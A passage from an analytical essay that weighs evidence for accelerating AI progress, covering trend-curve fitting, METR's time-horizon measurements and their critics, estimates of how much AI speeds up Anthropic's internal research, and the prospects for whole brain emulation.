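| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 89% |

In practice the exponential and logistic curves are even harder to tell apart, because a forecaster does not know the true doubling time. An exponential curve that doubles every 12.3 months stays within about 6% of the logistic curve for the first seven years. Von Foerster's estimates were typically 7% off his curve, and few measures of AI are that accurate.

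A good exponential fit is therefore poor evidence either that there is no ceiling or that one is near. Sceptics often say that every exponential turns out to be an S-curve. They may well be right, but they cannot tell from the early data whether growth will stop soon or after another thousandfold increase. A curve with a ceiling of 10,000 would have reached 31.9 in year 5 instead of 31. They need another reason to expect a ceiling at a particular height, such as a physical limit or an input that is about to run out.

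### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the singularity on his law of accelerating returns. According to this law, evolution and technology use the products of each stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. In a 2001 essay, he concluded that progress in the twenty-first century would equal roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

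Ray Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of the computations per second that $1,000 buys, beginning with the mechanical calculators of around 1900. By his figures, the number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He thought that progress in any one technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but that engineers sustain the overall trend by switching to a new technology. They had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

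This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the end of one kind of chip must end the trend. But it relies on four past changes of technology to predict a fifth, and the graph plots the price of computing rather than intelligence.

Kurzweil also plotted milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago each happened and how long the next took to follow. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line, which appears to show milestones arriving ever faster. But events that happened a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago lie on such a line too, and anyone who remembers recent history in more detail than the distant past will tend to produce a similar list. In 2006 the writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that a chart made this way would always put the singularity close to the date the chart was drawn.

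Kurzweil answered complaints about his choice of milestones by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. All of them showed acceleration, so he probably had not picked events to suit his thesis. However, the compilers were all looking back from roughly the same date. Using more lists reduces the effect of individual taste but does not remove a bias that all the compilers share.

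Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected many of these lists for a paper in 2002. He combined them into 28 milestones and found that a logistic curve could describe them too. On that curve, the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis accused Kurzweil of mistaking an S-curve for an exponential and of seeing a "knee", where growth suddenly takes off, in a curve that has none. He was right about the knee, because its apparent position depends on the scale of the graph. If something doubles every year, it seems to take off around year 7 on a graph that goes up to 1,000, and around year 17 on a graph that goes up to a million.

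The choice of milestones is as much a problem for Modis. In 2021 he wrote that nothing in the previous twenty years compared with the internet, the transistor, DNA or nuclear energy, though the exponential trend predicted five such milestones. Someone who counted smartphones, gene editing and language models would disagree, and Modis was judging his own forecast. His logistic curve, based on only 28 dates, also implied that the universe was about halfway through its life.

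The best-known exchange about Kurzweil's law took place in *Technology Review* in October 2011. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, wrote with the computer scientist Mark Greaves that the law only described the past, and that such laws can stop holding. They added that superhuman AI needs new software as well as fast hardware, and that writing this software would require either a detailed understanding of the brain or an equally difficult effort from scratch. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow this work, because scientists need ever more specialised knowledge as they learn more about a natural system.

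Kurzweil replied that Allen had confused the end of one technology with the end of the trend. He compared his law to the laws of gases, which hold even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. On software, he cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for roughly a thousandfold improvement and better algorithms for another 43,000-fold.

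Kurzweil's comparison with gases is weak, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has derived his law from the behaviour of engineers. The planning problem is also a single example that suited Kurzweil's case. But Allen was extrapolating too, from the slow progress of neuroscience and AI up to 2011. Language models have since improved enormously without a detailed theory of the brain. This shows that slow progress in neuroscience need not hold back AI in the way Allen expected, but it does not establish Kurzweil's law.

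### Fitting rival curves to AI progress

It is always possible to find a curve that fits all the data, so predicting data the curve was not fitted to is a harder test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied this test to four measures of AI progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

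They compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and checked its predictions for the following months. Then they added the next data point and repeated the process. They ranked the curves mainly by their average error over six months. A curve that closely fits every past fluctuation tends to do badly on this test.

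Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On those three, the best fit for prediction was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training them for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

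The acceleration looks solid for these three measures, but its shape is much less certain. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines, yet a straight line implies steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies a singularity. None of the eight curves was S-shaped, so the test could not estimate a ceiling, though it did allow for a change of slope, which could have been a slowdown.

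Epoch's page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. We would expect this if progress sped up once and then stayed steady. It does not rule out a hyperbola with a distant singularity, which would look almost straight for years.

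All three measures that accelerated depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This makes it much easier to train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check, such as management or legal strategy, and Epoch AI warns against assuming that the acceleration is general.

### METR's time horizon

METR's graph of time horizons has become the most influential trend line in AI. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures to find its time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The curve describes how performance falls with task length, not growth over time.

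A time horizon of 12 hours does not mean that a model works for 12 hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. If each doubling in task length halves the odds of success, a model with a 12-hour horizon at a 50% success rate has a horizon of only 3 hours at 80%.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

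METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the length at which it would fail half the time either depends on a few very long tasks or is longer than any task in the set. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore the latest reliable value for a leading model, and we cannot tell from METR's graph whether the trend has since sped up, continued or levelled off.

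The forecast also depends on which years we fit. In METR's January table, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 on, but every 196 days over the whole period from 2019. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings beyond that of Opus 4.6. The faster trend reaches it around January 2027 and the slower one around the end of February 2028.

### The case against METR's graph

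In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too artificial for us to learn much from them about real work. They have automatic scoring, single mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. METR's researchers scored the tasks for "messiness" to capture such differences. No model in their original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

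That figure is out of date. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The rate of improvement also matters more to a forecast than the level, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR's results were fairly consistent across levels of messiness. But Witkin still has a point, because even METR's messier tasks are quite tidy. They averaged 3.2 on a scale of 0 to 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Results on tidy tasks alone can't show that the trend will be the same for such work.

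Witkin also objects to how METR measured the time people take to complete its tasks. METR paid engineers by the hour, so they earned more if they took longer, though bonuses for finishing quickly would push them in the other direction. The sample was also very small, with about three successful attempts per task in the part of the test that matters most, and METR recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional network.

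The effect of errors in the recorded human times depends on whether they grow with task length. If every recorded time is twice as long as it should be, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 6, but the doubling time stays the same. The forecast then moves later by one doubling, or about three months at the recent rate. An error that gets worse on longer tasks is more serious because it changes the doubling time. If each doubling in the recorded time is really an increase of only 74%, a doubling time of 89 days becomes 111.

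Some of the tasks also have published solutions that models may have seen in training. METR acknowledges this for about a third of the larger collection that supplied most of the tasks. Memorised answers would raise the scores, and would also distort the trend if newer models had memorised more of them. METR would need new, unpublished tasks to measure this effect.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the collection of tasks but call the vertical axis arbitrary. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends on its length. One could probably assemble a set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that gave GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds, and another that gave it 20 minutes. They also ask where songwriting would go on the axis, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for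 years.

Marcus and Davis are right that a time horizon means little without the tasks that produced it, but they go too far when they conclude that METR's graph cannot support predictions. METR tests all the models on largely the same tasks, so it can still measure how fast they improve at those tasks. In early 2025 it estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour, that rate predicted a little over three hours a year later, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, but the prediction was too low.

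Marcus and Davis also object that software may be a special case. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, though they were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving improved more slowly. So the trend extends beyond programming, but forecasts for a particular kind of work require data on that work.

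### What would keep the AI trend going

Epoch AI links the acceleration to several changes that came at about the same time. Developers began using much more reward-based training, and models began using more computing power to reason before answering. The first reasoning models may have brought a one-time gain, like the fall in child mortality to a low level. Since then, scores have kept rising partly because of further training and more computing power, which cost money. A company that spent $1 billion on computing and doubled its spending every year would be spending about $1 trillion after ten years.

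A forecaster who extends a trend line to 2035 has to explain who will pay for the extra spending, or what will replace it. A sceptic who expects a plateau in 2028 has to say which input will run out by then, and why developers will not find a substitute as chip engineers repeatedly did. The most important possible substitute is AI's own contribution to AI research, whose effects a trend line cannot separate from those of more money and more chips.

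## Checking whether AI already speeds up its own development

To separate AI's contribution to AI research from that of money and chips, we need evidence from inside the companies that do the research. Some of it became public in 2025 and 2026, mostly about Anthropic. People cite it for four claims that they often run together:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| AI writes much of the code. | Records of who or what wrote each change to a company's software |
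| Researchers get more done. | A comparison of useful output with and without AI, ideally with chance deciding who may use it |
| Capabilities advance faster. | Comparable test scores over several years, and a reason to think that AI caused the change |
| The process sustains itself without people. | An AI system that develops a better successor while no person sets the goals, writes the code or checks the results |

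Any of these claims can be true while the ones below it are false. AI could write thousands of lines of code that nobody needs. Researchers who finish their own work sooner may have to wait for computing power. Capabilities could advance twice as fast, but only while people direct the work.

As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that AI writes code at Anthropic and fairly strong evidence that researchers there are more productive. This evidence makes faster progress likely, though outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case. It also counts against the claim that AI development there no longer needs people.

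### AI-written code

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. These are the company's own figures, but it can count lines of code without relying on anyone's estimates.

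A high share of AI-written code does not by itself mean that research has changed much. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into code a chip can run, have produced nearly all machine code for decades. They made programmers far more productive but did not replace them.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Asking researchers whether AI helps them may give misleading answers, since a trial in early 2025 showed that people can judge this badly. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the developers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, when it had actually increased it by about 20% on average.

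METR then began a larger trial, which had around 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). But some developers now refused to take part, and others kept some of their work out of the study. People are most likely to do this when they expect to lose a lot by working without AI, so the trial missed many of the cases where AI helped most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest, and that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

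The developers in that trial used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so sceptics who still cite the slowdown as evidence about current AI are out of date. The warning about self-reports is still relevant, because Kwa attributes only part of the misjudgement to the developers' inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of what they produced. The two can differ a great deal. Kwa describes colleagues who used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Someone who does such a job in one hour instead of twenty is twenty times faster at a task they would never have done by hand. METR considers surveys flawed but useful, since they are cheap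 and can address questions that nobody could study otherwise.

The fourfold productivity gain of spring 2026 was the median answer in a March survey of Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The October figure came from informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already asked Anthropic for details of the March survey, including what the question was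 and how long people spent answering it.

Weak surveys are also poor evidence that AI is not helping much. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before automating all of it.

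### Working out research output from code

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the eightfold increase in code. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. In the simplest economic model he used, total output depends on the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI:

increase in researcher output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

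If they spent half their time coding and AI helped only with code, output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The model also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, but Kwa found that changing this assumption hardly affects the estimated rise in researcher output. If the two are fairly strong complements, so that more code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers shift the time they save to other work. Coding must then become about 23 times faster for total code to rise eightfold, and researcher output rises 2.75-fold. If they are good substitutes, so that more code can make up for less of other work, researchers spend more of their time coding. Coding then needs to be only about five times faster, and researcher output rises 2.9-fold.

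The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough central estimate of this padding is 1.83. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, as Kwa thinks likely, researcher output rises by only 1.8 to 2.1 times. Researchers may also write more code than is useful because writing it with AI is fun.

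Kwa's central estimate is that coding tools made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. He warns that others at METR disagree with him and that only Claude has checked his mathematics. Even so, the claim that output roughly doubled or more is much better supported than the staff's own figures, because only large errors in several places would reduce the estimate to almost no gain.

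Research also depends on its other main input, computing power. To account for this, Kwa uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the speed of research rises with researcher output to the power of 0.55. By this rule, a 2.8-fold increase in output makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold increase. This may be why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its overall pace, even though its researchers were probably more than twice as productive.

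### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much better data later that year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records. Zvi, a blogger who covers AI, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could see data including the scores of unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, and past improvements in algorithms.

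METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval accounts only for the scatter of the scores around the fitted lines, not for the possibility that the index is a poor measure or that METR fitted the wrong kind of line. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

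The judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own caution that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. The best models also now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's follow-up on publicly available models, describes the same difficulty.

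Public data show a smaller change. When METR included models from all developers, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was already improving, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the combined figure would be misleading. Epoch AI's own index, which covers released models, showed no clear second acceleration between 2024 and September 2026.

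Part of the gap comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's previous estimate was 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included new internal models. The tests may differ too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of why the two indexes differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and long multi-step tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. He thinks coding matters more for a feedback loop, so he would watch Anthropic's index. This seems reasonable, but it also means the acceleration may be largest in the work that AI companies most want to automate.

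The disagreement should be temporary if METR is right. Once Anthropic and its competitors release models as good as the internal ones, public indexes should rise faster, at least on coding. If those indexes still show no acceleration by the end of 2027, the 1.9 figure will look like a quirk of Anthropic's index.

### A jump or a steeper slope

METR published its graph of the scores, so readers could try fitting other lines. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the graph in several ways. One version, which fits the data quite well, has a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Unlike the jump, which raises the scores once, the steeper slope moves them further above the old trend every year.

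dprkay concluded that progress was probably about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The same post raises the possibility that the whole pattern is noise, since each score has a large margin of error. But even the version with a jump needs a steeper slope afterwards, and 1.63 lies well within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. The existence of some acceleration at Anthropic therefore does not depend on METR's choice of line, although its size does.

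### From a faster trend to its cause

A doubling in the rate of progress is not yet evidence that AI caused the doubling. METR considered the most obvious alternative, the computing power used for training, and was confident that this was not the cause. Training compute was still growing and contributing to progress, but if it grows at the same rate after October 2025 as before, it can't explain why progress sped up.

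Interviews and surveys suggested that AI could account for a doubling of the pace of research. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI provided 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI's additional help. That help would have made research about 1.7 times as fast.

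This is reasoning by elimination, so it depends on considering every plausible alternative. Anthropic also hired more researchers. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Better training data or a lucky discovery could also have contributed.

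Timing also helps show whether AI caused an acceleration. A model can help only with work done after it exists, and the results of that work take months to appear in a new model. An acceleration that began in October 2025 therefore cannot have much to do with Mythos, which came later. METR accepts this and says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

Kwa's method points in the same direction. He gives the amount of code per person for earlier quarters too, and his formula and Greenblatt's rule turn these into rough estimates of how much AI sped up research:

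| Period | Code per person compared with 2021–2024 | Implied researcher output | Implied speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| April–June 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

On these figures, AI's help in late 2025 was too small to double the pace of research, but by mid-2026 it was close to what METR's 80% implies. If much of the extra code is padding, the mid-2026 figure falls to about 1.5. The agreement is encouraging because one estimate comes from lines of code and the other mainly from test scores, but it is not strong confirmation because both depend on rough guesses by people at the same organisation.

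The staff's own estimates fit much less well. If researchers had become 12 times as productive, then by Greenblatt's rule research would be almost four times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

A controlled comparison would give better evidence than any of this. Anthropic could give each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others and compare their progress. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the trial would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second study of developers. It would still measure the progress of teams rather than of the whole company, but it wouldn't rely on people's guesses about their own productivity.

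### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report opens by stating that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can redraw the published graph but cannot test the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration.

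Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it gives people who cannot see the evidence no more reason to accept the conclusion.

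Zvi thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. METR describes the missing material more cautiously, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. We should not assume that the hidden evidence would remove the doubts about the public evidence, or that Anthropic hid it because it was weak.

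Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%, but there are good reasons to give it some weight. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models, and it was open about the redactions. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Zvi also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

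An earlier episode shows why outside access is valuable even without full publication. In its published risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was compatible with all this, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was.

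METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its status under its safety policy.

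### Whether the process still needs people

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, but the researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

Anthropic described an index of automated research in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The increase is striking, but Claude led this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Independent raters would have to score a sample of the same projects before anyone could rely much on the exact figure.

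Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might carry out nearly all of it by the end of that year. The two published percentages cannot support such precise dates. For February 2027, a straight line through them puts Claude's share at 51%, while an S-curve that levels off at 100% puts it at about 92%. If the projects that Claude took over first were the easiest, its share could also stall well below either figure. Even at 100%, people might still choose what to study and decide whether the results were right.

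The July 2026 study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, tested this more directly. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did similarly on one of the two questions. Two cases is a very small sample, the papers' authors may judge other approaches to their own questions harshly, and Anthropic has since released better models. But the result fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was accelerating engineering much more than research judgement.

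METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop capabilities from advancing over the following twelve months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Zvi goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But we cannot infer from a doubled rate of progress with people in charge how fast progress would be without them. Economic estimates of whether the feedback loop could sustain itself do not settle this either, because it could do so with a fixed number of people still directing the research.

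Anthropic could provide better evidence by letting a model develop a small successor from start to finish while outside observers recorded every human intervention. If the observers recorded none, and the successor beat one that the company's researchers had built with the same computing power, that would be the first real evidence that AI can improve itself without people.

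## Checking whether a brain could be copied into a computer

Whole brain emulation could produce a machine with human abilities even if AI never learned to improve itself, and anyone who hopes to be uploaded depends on it. Under the usual plan, which destroys the brain, technicians would preserve it, cut it into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, trace the cells through the stack and run a model of them on a computer. Research teams have done much of this for the fruit fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, but the neuroscientists reporters consulted did not believe it.

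### The 2008 roadmap

In May 2007, specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology met in Oxford to discuss what an emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a roadmap based on those discussions. It defines a simulation as reproducing only a system's outward behaviour, and an emulation as also reproducing the internal causes of that behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory, or at least show that it was gone.

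Emulating a brain does not require understanding how it produces thought. A programmer can emulate an old games console without understanding the games, by copying how each component responds to its inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly hoped to copy the brain's parts and the local rules they follow, and let the behaviour emerge. But this requires knowing which parts matter. They listed eleven levels of detail, from a diagram of mental functions (level 1) to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). Most people at the workshop expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6.

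| Level | What the model includes |
|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5 | Level 4, plus the ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of the cell |
| 6 | Level 5, plus the concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |

The poll was informal and its respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on emulation, so it is weak evidence. Two respondents thought that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which include the structure and location of protein complexes.

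Brain emulation assumes what physicists call scale separation. An engineer can predict the output of a laser without following every atom in it, because the small-scale details average out. Nobody can do this with turbulence, where small eddies affect large ones. If the brain resembles the laser at some level of detail, a model at that level can leave out everything below it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles turbulence all the way down to single molecules. They also mention a possible difficulty, that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, but a model that includes every neuron would capture such effects. Because brains are noisy, an emulation doesn't have to predict exactly what the original would have done. It only has to stay within the range of what the original might have done with different noise.

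The roadmap also defines several levels of success. A functional emulation produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of a brain, such as sleeping and waking states. A species-generic emulation has the full range of behaviour and learning of its species. An individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. The roadmap leaves aside whether such an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person.

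### Six steps and their obstacles

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field 17 years after the roadmap and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. One of the five co-authors, Philip Shiu, works for Eon Systems and built the fly brain model the company later used, so they are hardly hostile to the idea. They still describe at least one serious obstacle at every step.

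| Step | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Preserve the tissue | It is unresolved whether preserved structure alone contains a person's memories. |
| Scan it | Electron microscopes are slow for large brains and reveal little about molecules. |
| Trace the connectome | People must still correct the software's errors, especially in large, branching mammalian neurons. |
| Infer how cells and synapses behave | Researchers very rarely have the wiring and the activity of the same animal. |
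| Run the model | Computer memory and the links between chips limit simulations of mammalian brains. |
| Test it against the original | The field has no standard tests, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. |

The fourth step is probably the hardest. Scientists can scan preserved tissue for as long as they like, but they can record activity only in a living brain, and physics limits how many neurons they can record at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. Researchers emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer the behaviour of billions of unrecorded cells from their structure.

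There is some encouraging evidence for the first step. *Structural brain preservation* argues that long-term memory does not need continuous brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients' memories and personalities survive largely intact. The same is true of some avalanche victims whose hearts stopped in the cold. Worms have also kept learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them, although *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which shares an author with the worm study, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the result. These cases make it likely that long-term memories depend on something that stays in place while the brain is inactive. Short-term memories probably depend on activity that would be lost. In all these cases, though, a living brain started working again by itself, so the scientists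 did not need to know where the memories were. Reading memories from dead tissue is much harder because it requires that knowledge.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, or 300 by Zanichelli and colleagues' count. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. Forty years after the connectome was published, no one has fully emulated the worm.

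One minor reason is that White's team built the 1986 map from sections of three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male, rather than from a single worm. Others have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that some synapses differ even between genetically identical animals.

The main reason is that the map does not show how the cells behave. Most of the worm's neurons are thought to pass on smoothly varying signals instead of firing, and scientists had measured only a few of the ion channels that shape those signals. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, had to use many values measured in other species. Its virtual worm could crawl, but as of 2018 signals went only from the simulated nervous system to the body, so the neurons could not respond to anything the body sensed.

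An experiment in 2023 showed that better values for the known connections would not have been enough. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes other than those expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they share no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, a large family of such chemicals, which act over times ranging from seconds to hours.

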